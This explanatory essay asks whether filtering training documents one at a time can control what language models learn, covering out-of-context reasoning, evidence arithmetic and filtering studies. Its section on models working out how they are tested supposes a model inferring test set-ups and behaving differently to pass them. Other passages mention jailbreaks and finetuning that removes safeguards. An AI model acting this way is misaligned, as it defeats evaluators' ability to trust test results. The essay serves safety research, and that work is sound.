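# Knowledge spread across training documents: why it is hard to monitor and control what language models learn

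## What a model can learn that no single document says

A large language model gets nearly all of its knowledge from the text its developers train it on. Some of that knowledge is written in a particular web page or paper, but the model has assembled some of it from pieces in many documents, none of which states the result. Developers who want to keep a piece of knowledge out of a model usually check the training documents one at a time and remove the ones that contain it. This kind of check can miss a fact that no single document states.

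### How a corpus becomes a set of weights

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a "weight". In pretraining, the long first stage, an algorithm feeds the network text, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, lowering the sum of −log p(next token | text so far) over the whole corpus. Finetuning is a later, much shorter stage that uses a dataset the developers choose for a particular purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of training a general model further on radiological images.

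Every document adjusts the same weights, and no step in this procedure stores a document separately. Later texts mostly overwrite adjustments peculiar to one document, while adjustments that many documents share add up. The model therefore accumulates whatever helps with prediction across the corpus, from spelling to the capital of France to how a recipe usually goes.

A model also has very little room to store individual documents. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so anything a model retained had to be memorised. They found a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is roughly a weight). They also cite a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. If the ceiling holds at that size, which is larger than anything they trained,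 the model has room for about 29 billion bits, or roughly one bit for every 500 tokens. On ordinary text, their models memorised particular samples until the capacity ran out, then memorised less and learned reusable patterns instead. Addition is one such pattern, since a model that has learned it can give the right sum for an equation it has never seen.

Models recite some passages word for word, mostly ones that appear often in the training data. But for an average document, Morris and colleagues predict that nobody can reliably tell from most modern models whether it was in the training data. So an overseer cannot simply look up what a model has learned about a subject, but can question the model, study the numbers inside it, or infer from the training data what it learned.

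### Filters and audits

These options correspond to three kinds of check. Document filtering scores each training document separately for unwanted content and removes those above a threshold. A dataset audit examines the training data, before or after training, to judge what a model will learn or has learned from it. A model audit examines the trained model's answers or internal states to find out what it has learned.

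Developers already filter training data heavily to remove duplicates, harmful material, and sometimes text that contains dangerous knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites web-scale datasets as one reason developers struggle to curate and control pretraining. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), poor curation may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, and fixing it may require retraining from scratch.

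A filter scores each document without considering the others and deletes it if the score is too high. If two documents are harmless separately but together reveal information the filter is meant to remove, neither score reflects this. Both documents stay in the training data unless the developers set the threshold so low that the filter removes everything on the subject.

### Four ways for knowledge to be spread

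In the simplest case, many documents state the same fact. For example, biographies, fan pages and encyclopedia entries all state that Taylor Swift was born in 1989. To keep a model from learning this, someone would have to find every copy, including translations and offhand mentions. The fact may appear thousands of times, so a filter that misses a small share of the copies can still leave many in the training data. But each copy states the fact, so a good enough classifier would recognise it.

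Two facts in separate documents can together imply a third that neither document states. In the classic example, from 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson compared the titles of two bodies of medical literature, one on fish oil and one on Raynaud's disease, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes. As *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* recounts, Swanson noticed that Raynaud's patients tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump, and that fish oil contains a fatty acid that reduces both. He hypothesized that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and a later clinical study supported this. Neither literature contained this connection. To keep a reader from making it, a censor would have had to delete one of the premises, and both were ordinary medical findings with many other uses.

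A pattern can also be so faint in each document that it shows only across hundreds of them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies this in word embeddings, simple models that give each word a list of numbers based only on which other words appear near it. In these embeddings, the months form a circle in calendar order. The researchers took the table of word co-occurrences for English Wikipedia, blanked out every entry that paired one month with another, and built the embeddings again. The circle (drawn without the ambiguous "May") still came back in the right order, so it does not depend on people mentioning neighbouring months together.

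It came back because a great many other words carry the season. "Ski" turns up more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the other way round. Karkada and colleagues model this by supposing that word i appears at time of year t with probability

P(i | t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where tᵢ is the word's own season and g is a bump that peaks at zero. Averaged over the year, the chance of finding two words together becomes

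P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on the gap between their seasons. The time of year, t, is not an entry in the table, yet it shapes a large part of it. The seasonal signal grows with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion touched only 144 entries in a table of 25,000 words by 25,000. A handful of strongly seasonal words sufficed to restore the order of the months; the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not. The deletion experiment used word embeddings and not a large language model, though the same circle appears inside large models too.

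Word patterns also carry information about geography. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, averaged the embeddings of the words in place names and fitted a linear formula to predict latitude and longitude. On places not used in the fitting, the formula accounted for 50 to 59 percent of the variation, against roughly 90 percent for the same kind of formula applied to the internal states of Meta's language model Llama-2. Texts about neighbouring places share words for language, culture and weather, which is enough to locate the places roughly. Barenholtz cautions that decoding coordinates from a model does not show that the model has anything like a map. More generally, a model may never use information that an analyst can extract from its weights, so any claim that it "knows" something needs support from its behaviour, such as correct answers to questions.

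A model can also pick up a disposition, such as a tone or a preference, rather than a fact, from a dataset as a whole. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that Betley and colleagues trained to answer with bird names from the 19th century. Afterwards it acted in general as though it came from that century, although each training example was just an old name for a bird. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, summarise related work in which models that had learned always to take the risky option of two could report that they were risky. The training data did not mention risk, according to Evans (2026) in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*.

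For split premises, faint patterns and dispositions, there may be no document that states what the model learns. Whether the knowledge is "in" the data then depends partly on what "in" means. Commenters on a forum post by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues disagreed about this. One held that models can build up patterns that are not present in the training data, while another asked whether "the vibe of Victorian poetry" is present in it, and thought that it is. The distinction makes no practical difference to someone filtering the data, because the vibe belongs to the poems collectively and remains after any one of them is deleted. In real corpora, a fact that follows from scattered evidence has often also been stated outright somewhere, which makes it hard to tell afterwards how a model learned it.

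### Out-of-context reasoning

To use scattered evidence, a model has to combine it. In out-of-context reasoning, a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning, but neither the premises nor the steps appear in its context window (the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far). *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a primer on the subject, uses the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If the model immediately gives the correct answer, Camilo José Cela, it has presumably combined two facts that it learned separately, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year. This is called multi-hop reasoning, here with two hops.

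The same model could instead reason in context, writing out that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year's prize before giving the answer. The answer is the same, but an overseer can read how the model reached it. Many current systems write long chains of thought like this before they answer. In-context reasoning can also start from premises that the user supplies. *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2023 set of slides by Evans, illustrates the contrast with a simple inference. For in-context reasoning, the prompt contains "A implies B", "A", and the question of whether B is true. For out-of-context reasoning, "A implies B" is in one training document and "A" is in another, and the prompt contains only the question.

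The idea dates from 2023, when Berglund and colleagues finetuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including Pangolin, which speaks German. When prompted as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Definitions have varied since, and it is often unclear whether an answer reflects reasoning or memory. Evans acknowledges this and uses questions whose answers a model is unlikely to have memorised. Inventing the facts is a stricter method. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found that models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was real.

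Newer models have become much better at combining real facts without written reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7 percent of two-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got 46 percent, and 60 percent when the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

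Inductive out-of-context reasoning draws on many observations, rather than the two facts needed for the Nobel question. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and defined it using a hidden quantity z, the latent fact. Each of the training documents d₁, …, dₙ depends on z but is only an indirect observation of it. After training, the model must answer questions that also depend on z but look quite different from the documents, with none of the documents in the prompt. To answer well, it must have worked out z from the collection. In experiments with hidden cities, biased coins and unnamed functions, models could sometimes do this.

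If the steps are not on the page, where do they happen? For the Nobel question, Evans assumes that they happen in the forward pass, the single run through the network's layers that produces the next token. In some inductive cases part of the reasoning could be said to take place over the course of training, as the model finds a compact way to predict its data. Treutlein and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they put the observations in the prompt and skipped the finetuning, the model did much worse, which suggests that it was not simply recalling examples and working out z on the spot. (The comparison is a rough one, with at most 200 examples in the prompt against thousands in training.)

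An auditor might in principle find a conclusion in the model's weights if it formed during training. But a conclusion that forms in the forward pass may not exist until someone asks the right question, so the auditor has to think of that question first.

### Two worries

A developer might delete every statement of a hazardous fact about, say, making a pathogen, but leave implicit evidence for it in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. If the model can infer the fact from what remains, a malicious user can ask for it. When Treutlein and colleagues published their results in 2024, they thought it unlikely that models could yet infer anything dangerous this way, because the tasks they tested were simple and the results brittle, but they expected the ability to grow with model size. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still listed as an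 open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from benign data that passed the filters.

A model may also have learned things its overseers are unaware of. Developers test models for bad behaviour with traps, such as a staged chance to misbehave unobserved, and with lie detectors. The training data probably discusses these methods in general terms but omits the exact prompts and set-ups. To get past the tests, a model would have to work out from those discussions what a test looks like and how to behave in one. If it did this without writing down any reasoning, neither searching the training data for the test prompts nor reading the model's output would reveal it.

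## The case that checking documents one by one cannot control what a model learns

A filter can fail by overlooking a page that states the unwanted fact, and a better classifier would fix that. In 2024 Treutlein, Choi and colleagues raised a possibility that a better classifier would not fix: implicit evidence for a hazardous fact F can remain after every statement of F is gone. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

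1. A document filter scores each document without considering the others.
2. The evidence for a fact can be split among many documents so that none of them reveals it.
3. Training adds up the evidence from all the documents.
4. Therefore, a corpus can pass the filter and still teach the model the fact.

Document filters by definition score each document separately, and arithmetic shows that evidence can be split across documents. Whether training adds that evidence up is an empirical question. Treutlein and colleagues asked whether a model could piece the hints together, and whether it could do so without any written reasoning. They wrote that if so, this would be a substantial challenge for anyone trying to monitor and control what models learn. The conclusion is only that this can happen, which leaves open how often it happens and for which facts.

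### How weak evidence adds up

Take a document d and compare how probable its text would be if F were true with how probable it would be if F were false. The logarithm of this ratio is the document's log-likelihood ratio for F:

ℓ(d) = log [ P(d | F) / P(d | not F) ].

A document has a positive value if it is evidence for F, a negative value if it is evidence against F, and a value of zero if it is unrelated to F. A reliable page that states F outright has a large value, because it is much more likely to exist if F is true. Implicit evidence has a small positive value.

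By Bayes' rule, an ideal reasoner who reads d multiplies the odds of F by the likelihood ratio. Now suppose the documents are independent given F, and also given not-F. This means that for someone who already knows whether F is true, the text of one document gives no further clue to the text of another. The ratios then multiply, so their logarithms add:

log odds of F after reading d₁, …, dₙ = log odds before + ℓ(d₁) + … + ℓ(dₙ).

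Suppose each of 1,000 documents raises the odds of F by 1 percent. Reading one of them would raise a reader's confidence in F from 50 percent to about 50.25 percent, and nobody checking that document alone would have a reason to flag it. Together, the 1,000 documents multiply the odds by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. They would move a reader from odds of 1,000 to 1 against F to about 21 to 1 in favour.

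Real evidence is noisier, and some of it points the wrong way. In one of the tasks in *Connecting the Dots*, each training document contains the result of a single coin flip, and the model has to tell whether the coin lands heads 80 percent of the time or 70 percent. Each head multiplies the odds of the 80 percent coin by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. If the coin really is the 80 percent one, the average contribution of a flip is

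0.8 · log(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.026 nats

(a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). After 122 flips the expected total is about 3.14 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 23 to 1. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that 122 is the smallest number of flips that lets any decision rule pick the right coin 90 percent of the time. For 95 percent it takes 200. (Odds of 23 to 1 might suggest a success rate above 90 percent, but this is the typical outcome, and an unlucky run of tails can still point to the wrong coin.)

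A filter can do nothing useful with these documents, because each contains an "H" or a "T" and none reveals the bias more than the others.

The same arithmetic shows how strict a filter would have to be. Suppose a filter measures ℓ(d) exactly and deletes every document above a threshold τ. If n documents bear on F, the ℓ(d) values of those that remain can still add up to as much as nτ. Suppose 10,000 documents bear on F and the developer will accept at most a tenfold rise in the odds, which is 2.3 nats. In the worst case, τ then has to be 0.00023, so the filter must delete any document that raises the odds by more than 0.023 percent. Real filters estimate whether a document is about an unwanted subject rather than measuring ℓ(d).

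### What a lower threshold removes

Developers can still lower the threshold on the filters they have. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports how much data this can remove, using a filter for biology knowledge that serves as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. The filter first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the training data, and the rest go to a classifier, which estimates the probability that a document contains the unwanted knowledge. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the filter removed 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents. When the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, they lost 8.42 percent, or about 35 million of 410 million documents.

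The term list caught 98 percent of the target documents in a labelled test set, but only 44 to 58 percent of the documents it flagged were targets. Targets made up more than a third of the test set. They are presumably much rarer on the web, so false alarms should make up a larger share of the documents it flags there.

The researchers also ran the classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 on data for a later phase of training, and looked at a sample of what it removed. The sample included:

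- a review of whether infections play a role in Crohn's disease
- a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients
- a news story about oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant
- the Wikipedia page for a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately over-filtered, and their strictest filter lowered the average score on general benchmarks by less than one percentage point. By that measure, a developer can remove this much text with little harm to the model. But they were looking for fairly explicit material. Standard laboratory protocols, which are part of everyday biology, can contain implicit evidence, and a threshold low enough to catch these protocols would remove much of biology from the training data.

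A filter can target a whole field, but removing a large field means losing much of the training data. *DETER* (2026), which studies ways of suppressing a subject during pretraining, used a filter to remove medicine from a corpus of educational web pages. The filter removed 20 percent of all the tokens and may still have missed some medical documents. Medicine also has no clear boundary, since evidence for a medical fact may appear in texts about nutrition, chemistry or insurance.

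With a finer filter, a low threshold removes less useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so an article with one medical sentence lost only that sentence. They trained models with 3 to 50 percent of the tokens removed. For the same loss of medical ability, models trained with token filtering kept more ability in biology than models trained with document filtering.

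Token filtering still doesn't deal with implicit evidence. The classifier labels a token by whether it relates to medical knowledge, which Rathi and Radford acknowledge is a proxy. They would like to remove whatever makes the model better at medicine, and some data does that without containing medical knowledge. They also recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. A document filter would have had to discard a lot of English to remove those phrases. A token filter could have deleted just the French, but it has nothing to delete when no phrase states the fact it is meant to remove.

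### Copies, combinations and real learners

The 21,000-fold example assumes independent documents, and documents on the web are often not independent. News sites reprint the same agency report, and a hundred articles may rest on one study. To allow for this, each document's contribution has to take account of the documents already counted:

log [ P(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁, F) / P(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁, not F) ].

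An exact reprint of an earlier document adds nothing. If the 1,000 documents in the example were all copies of 50 originals, they would multiply the odds by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.6. (The coin data in *Connecting the Dots* was not a series of independent flips either. The researchers wrote 120 distinct documents and repeated each one as often as the coin's bias required.)

Dependence between documents can also make the problem worse. In another task from *Connecting the Dots*, each hidden variable is 0 or 1, and each document reveals only whether the sum of a few variables is odd or even. Suppose one document states that X₁ + X₂ + X₃ is odd, and another that X₂ + X₃ is even. Together they prove that X₁ is 1. But if a reader who knows nothing about the variables sees only one of the documents, the probability that X₁ is 1 stays at exactly 50 percent. So ℓ(d) is zero for both documents, and even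 the perfect filter would let them through. Swanson's discovery about fish oil was a bit like this, since neither medical literature pointed to the treatment without the other.

The best reason to think that training resembles ideal reasoning is that pretraining lowers the model's total loss on the corpus. Compare two models that predict the text perfectly, except that one assumes F and the other assumes not-F. The difference between their total losses equals the log-likelihood ratio of the whole corpus, which is the sum of the ℓ(d) if the documents are independent. So training favours the model that assumes F, by an amount that grows with every document.

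But that amount may be tiny. In the example, the improvement from the 1,000 documents is about 10 nats. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on 500 billion tokens, and the total loss on a corpus of that size is on the order of a trillion nats. An ideal reasoner would still use the 10 nats, but a training algorithm makes small adjustments to a model with limited capacity and is not guaranteed to find so small an improvement.

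Real models also weigh evidence badly. Treutlein and colleagues found that models trained on flips of a coin that landed heads 80 percent of the time predicted heads more than 90 percent of the time. When they gave GPT-3.5 distances that pointed to Ankara, it identified the city as Istanbul, apparently because of a strong prior for famous cities. They built these datasets for the experiments, whereas pretraining data is more varied and full of irrelevant documents. They thought this could make such inferences harder, though the variety might also help.

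Some evidence is of no use to a given model. The likelihood ratio measures what a text implies for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. A document that gives the product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, but a model trained on it will not know them as a result. Learning from whether sums are odd or even is also a well-known hard problem, although GPT-3.5 managed small cases. The total evidence in a corpus therefore limits what a model could soundly infer from it, and a model may infer much less.

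Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested something close to the argument's premises on small models. They used facts that link two names, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, where at least ten sentences in the corpus mentioned both names. For each fact that a model had learned, they deleted every sentence they could find with both names in it. If one of the names was fairly rare, they also deleted the sentences that mentioned it alone. Then they trained a new model from scratch on what was left. The share of facts the model got right fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent on Wikipedia, and from 18.8 to 15.1 percent on a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text.

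Most of the accuracy survived the deletion of the sentences most likely to state the facts. This seems to support the argument strongly, but there are other possible explanations. The matching may have missed some ways of referring to a person or place. Deleting sentences also removed wrong answers that had been competing with right ones. Without "Warsaw", for example, a model could correctly pick "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. A model may also guess well from how common each answer is or from related facts. Guessing is arguably a use of implicit evidence too, since the language of a person's name is a clue to their birthplace, but it is much simpler than working out a laboratory procedure.

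Experiments on grammar gave a different result. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted all the sentences they could find that showed a particular grammatical rule, such as the agreement in "the boy hurt himself". For three of the four rules they tried, their larger models dropped to about chance or below. The earlier studies they review disagree. Patil and colleagues (2024) concluded that models can learn a rule from indirect evidence after a filter has removed the direct examples, while Oba and colleagues (2024) found that models failed to do this for invented words. Whether removing direct examples works therefore seems to depend on the kind of knowledge, and none of these experiments used a model close to current size.

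O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from only a small subset of training documents. If they are right, there is little scattered evidence for the facts that developers most want to remove, so the argument against checking documents one by one matters less in practice than in theory.

### Shadows of the removed knowledge

In an online discussion of *Deep Ignorance*, one commenter made a stronger version of the argument. Even if a developer removed every document about some weapon, the rest of the corpus would still contain what the commenter called "shadows" of the missing knowledge: general physics, accounts of experiments, engineering principles, and news and fiction that mention the weapon. A capable enough model could rebuild the knowledge from these, perhaps when a user describes what a device should do without naming it. It would do this using the same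 abilities that make it useful for other scientific work. On this view, the developer could prevent the reconstruction only by crippling the model, either by removing whole sciences from its training data or by making it worse at reasoning.

This argument goes further than the original in two ways. First, even a filter that scored the entire corpus at once would have to either leave in the indirect evidence or remove the science that contains it, so the problem doesn't depend on scoring documents separately. Second, the model could rebuild the knowledge step by step in writing rather than infer it silently. An overseer with access to the output could read those steps, but no overseer has that access when a user runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

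The commenter granted that language models might never manage this, because it resembles innovation, which models had been bad at. That was a fair description of models in 2025, but they have since become much better at original work. The commenter also thought that this might take less innovation than it seems, if the remaining pieces are close enough to the missing knowledge.

Another commenter suggested that a model so easy to keep ignorant can't be very smart. This is a reasonable caution about the experiments, because the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained had 6.9 billion parameters and, the researchers say, were less capable than other open models of similar size. If such a model can't rebuild what the filter removed, that is only weak evidence that a frontier model couldn't.

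The argument is strongest for knowledge that follows from general principles, as a lot of physics and engineering does. It is weaker for the experimental results that make up much of biology, such as which change to an organism has which effect, because these often can't be derived from anything else. If no document reports a result and nothing else in the corpus depends on it, no model can work it out by reasoning, and someone would have to do the experiment. Even when a model can reconstruct missing knowledge, doing so takes effort and produces mistakes, which a user without expertise may not notice. A filter may therefore still make knowledge harder to get and less reliable, even where it can't rule out that a model will recover it.

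### Models that work out how they are tested

For dangerous science, developers can start from a list of subjects. Such a list is harder to write for loss of control, the risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions and avoid being caught. In that case, the unwanted knowledge is about the model's own situation, including how developers test it and what they monitor.

For example, F might be "developers usually check for a certain behaviour in a certain way". Evidence for it could come from research papers, news reports, forum debates and software documentation. A filter would flag hardly any of these as dangerous, and many are useful for teaching a model about AI.

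Inferring such a statement would be harder than recognising a city from a list of distances. The model would have to combine many kinds of evidence, notice where sources contradict each other, and apply the result correctly to a test it had never seen, possibly on the first attempt. A model that only vaguely associated certain prompts with testing probably couldn't get past a well-designed test, though the association might make the results less trustworthy.

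A developer could try to remove the whole subject. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did roughly this to study whether text about AI affects how models behave. Its keyword filter was designed to catch most references to AI systems and nearly all negative portrayals of them, which meant accepting many false alarms. It flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data, slightly more than the biology term list did in *Deep Ignorance*. The resulting models did about as well as the others on capability benchmarks, but the paper describes the filter as probably unsuitable for production models.

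The shadows argument applies here too. People have always tested one another, through exams, surprise inspections, financial audits and undercover police work, and no one would delete all of that from a training corpus. A model that has learned about these practices, and has learned that it is a product some company is responsible for, has much of the information it needs to infer that it might be tested, even if its training data included nothing about AI safety.

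Filtering can still be useful. One commenter in the *Deep Ignorance* discussion proposed removing all text about AI alignment, which they thought might hold back a weaker system, though they expected a superintelligent one to get far without it. They also wanted to remove text about programming and hacking, but doubted that this would ever happen because the ability to write code is one of the main economic reasons to build these systems.

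## The case that filtering works well enough, and the case for examining the model instead

Critics of document filtering ask whether a filtered corpus can still teach a model a hazardous fact. Defenders of filtering mostly grant that it can, and ask how much the resulting model helps someone who wants to do harm. In a plain-language account of their work, O'Brien and colleagues write that they aim for resistance to tampering rather than robustness. They don't expect a filtered model to stay ignorant if someone finetunes it on an arbitrary amount of good material, but they hope that resistance is enough against people who have little of it.

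The usual alternative is to train a model on nearly everything and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Users get around refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make the model answer anyway. But a jailbreak can't extract something the model never learned. For open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* argues that enough finetuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful finetuning "sufficiently onerous". If that is right, filters should be compared with other imperfect safeguards.

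### Removing a whole field

Defenders of filtering also have an answer to the problem of implicit evidence. If the documents are independent, the total evidence for a fact F is a sum over the corpus, which splits into two parts:

total evidence for F = Σ ℓ(d) over documents in F's field + Σ ℓ(d) over all other documents.

A filter aimed at statements of F removes a few large terms from the first sum, while a filter aimed at the whole field removes most of that sum, including hints that nobody would recognise. So the false positives that make a broad filter look wasteful may be part of why it works. Removing a harmless paper on a related virus means the model learns less biology, but that paper may also have been one of the thousand documents that each raised the odds of F by 1 percent.

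This only helps if the second sum is small. *Open Technical Problems* presents the existing research as mildly encouraging, because filters that covered entire science or engineering domains seem to have produced more durable safeguards than filters for niche scientific topics. That fits the idea that a field's documents contain most of the evidence for its facts, though the studies differ in many other ways.

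Removing a field also removes useful knowledge from neighbouring fields. Rathi and Radford argue that large models can partly make up for this. An aggressive filter removes nearly all of the unwanted field and most of the neighbouring ones, but a large enough model can learn the neighbouring fields from what remains. They also found that more aggressive filters made their models worse in all areas. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, treat the filter's threshold as a setting that developers can adjust to suit a model's purpose. They call it an open question how precisely developers can target harmful information, since general scientific ability helps both legitimate and malicious users. The problem is worse in computer security, where attack and defence rely on much the same knowledge.

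### Details and regularities

If some hints survive filtering, whether a model can rebuild the missing knowledge from them should depend on the kind of knowledge. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because anyone who knows the rule for comparing numbers can work it out. What a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary, because nobody can work it out from a rule if the record is missing.

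Filtering removes facts that must be learned one by one more easily than facts that follow from a rule. Specifying a birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, and knowing a thousand other people's birthdays hardly reduces this. A thousand birthdays therefore take about 8,500 bits, and each one needs its own source, so a filter that deletes half of them removes that information. There are a million sums of two whole numbers below 1,000, but they all follow from one short rule, and if a filter deletes half of them, the other half still determine the rule.

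The tasks in *Connecting the Dots* are close to the regular end. For each hidden city, the researchers trained the model on 5,045 documents, all about the position of a single point on the map. The model already knew about Paris from pretraining and only had to link a new label to it. Its success shows that a model can recover a simple quantity from a lot of redundant evidence, which is much easier than recovering hundreds of unrelated details from a few hints each.

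When a model lacks a detail, it often makes one up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also extend a theorem by Kalai and Vempala about arbitrary facts. If a pretrained model's probabilities are well calibrated, its error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. For example, if 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once matters because it is a good estimate of how much remains unseen.

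A plausible false answer may be worse than no answer for someone trying to misuse a model. But the theorem can't settle the dispute about filtering, because it assumes that the training data doesn't determine whether an unseen fact is true. Critics of filtering doubt that this assumption holds for hazardous knowledge.

Most technical knowledge combines details that can be reasoned out with details that have to be found by experiment. A good baker who has never seen a croissant recipe could work out that the butter has to stay cold, and might guess the oven temperature to within twenty degrees, but would probably have to experiment to find the best number of folds. Suppose a procedure depends on 20 such details and fails if any of them is wrong. A model that guesses each detail correctly half the time, independently of the others, gets the whole procedure right about once in a million attempts.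 If hints that survive filtering raise the chance for each detail to 90 percent, it succeeds about one time in eight. Hints that help only modestly with each detail can therefore make a large difference to the whole procedure. If the user can reliably test each step separately, even a 50 percent chance per step is enough to complete all 20 in about 40 tries on average.

O'Brien and colleagues use a similar contrast to explain why filtering seems to work for some purposes and not others. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. They suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is true of propensities that require no precise knowledge, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. They think scientific and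 engineering facts are different. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the argument from information, since rudeness is a pattern that a model can pick up almost anywhere. The same reasoning suggests that filtering will work less well against skills such as finding flaws in software, where a model can work out a lot from its understanding of code.

### The price of rebuilding

Defenders of filtering measure their success as a cost. Suppose a developer spends an amount of computing C on training with filtered data, and the resulting model predicts medical text with average loss L. Let C₀(L) be the amount that would have reached the same loss on unfiltered data. Rathi and Radford call the ratio

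C / C₀(L)

the compute slowdown. If it is 100, the training run was worth only 1 percent of its cost as far as medicine is concerned. *DETER* uses a measure closer to an attacker's situation: the number of finetuning tokens it takes to bring the filtered model to the loss of an unfiltered one.

The computing for such an attack may be cheap. *Open Technical Problems* notes that thousands of steps of finetuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good data may be the bottleneck. Their experiments used attack data from WMDP, a research project that supplies test questions and papers on relatively harmless biology related to weapons. Its creators reported spending more than $200,000 on the datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues infer from this that collecting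 data for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help.

That inference is rough, because the $200,000 also paid for the tests, and an attacker who came across a suitable collection would pay much less. Only one person may need to pay, too. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that someone who strips the safeguards from an open model can share the modified version with many others. They also expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because these models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and finetune. Such groups are the least likely to be deterred by a bill of tens of thousands of dollars. So the cost argument seems strongest for models that an amateur can run at home, as long as nobody has already published a finetuned version.

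An attacker could also put the missing documents in the prompt instead of changing the weights, and filtering does little to prevent this. Filtering might still help a bit if the attacker doesn't have the documents and the model has to search for them. Human experts are better than novices at finding specialist information online, and a model that lacks the filtered knowledge may also be worse at searching than one that has it. *Open Technical Problems* says that, as far as its contributors know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

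Filtering may also make a model easier to monitor when the developer hosts it. Rathi and Radford expect an advanced model that lacks some piece of knowledge to need a lot of written reasoning to make up for it. A monitoring system would then have much more to read than a short answer from memory, unless the model can do the same reasoning without writing it out.

### Why examine the model?

Other researchers think it is better to inspect the trained model than its training documents. They argue that the model's behavior and internal representations are what matter, and these depend on its size and later training as well as on its data. If testers find that a model can help with a dangerous procedure, they don't need to know whether it learned this from a document the filter missed, inferred it from hints, or worked it out while answering.

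Two studies also suggest that a document's content can be a poor guide to its effect. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on questions and answers about economics that leaned left or right. The data was factually defensible and passed moderation, but the models' views also shifted on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, removed finetuning examples that displayed a trait, but the model trained on the remaining data often displayed it almost as much as one trained on all the data. Both studies concern dispositions rather than technical facts, so defenders of filtering can accept the results without changing their position much.

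Companies already rely heavily on examining models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies have published safety policies for their most advanced models. Every policy METR looked at in 2024 used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to stronger precautions. To apply these thresholds, a company has to test what its model can do.

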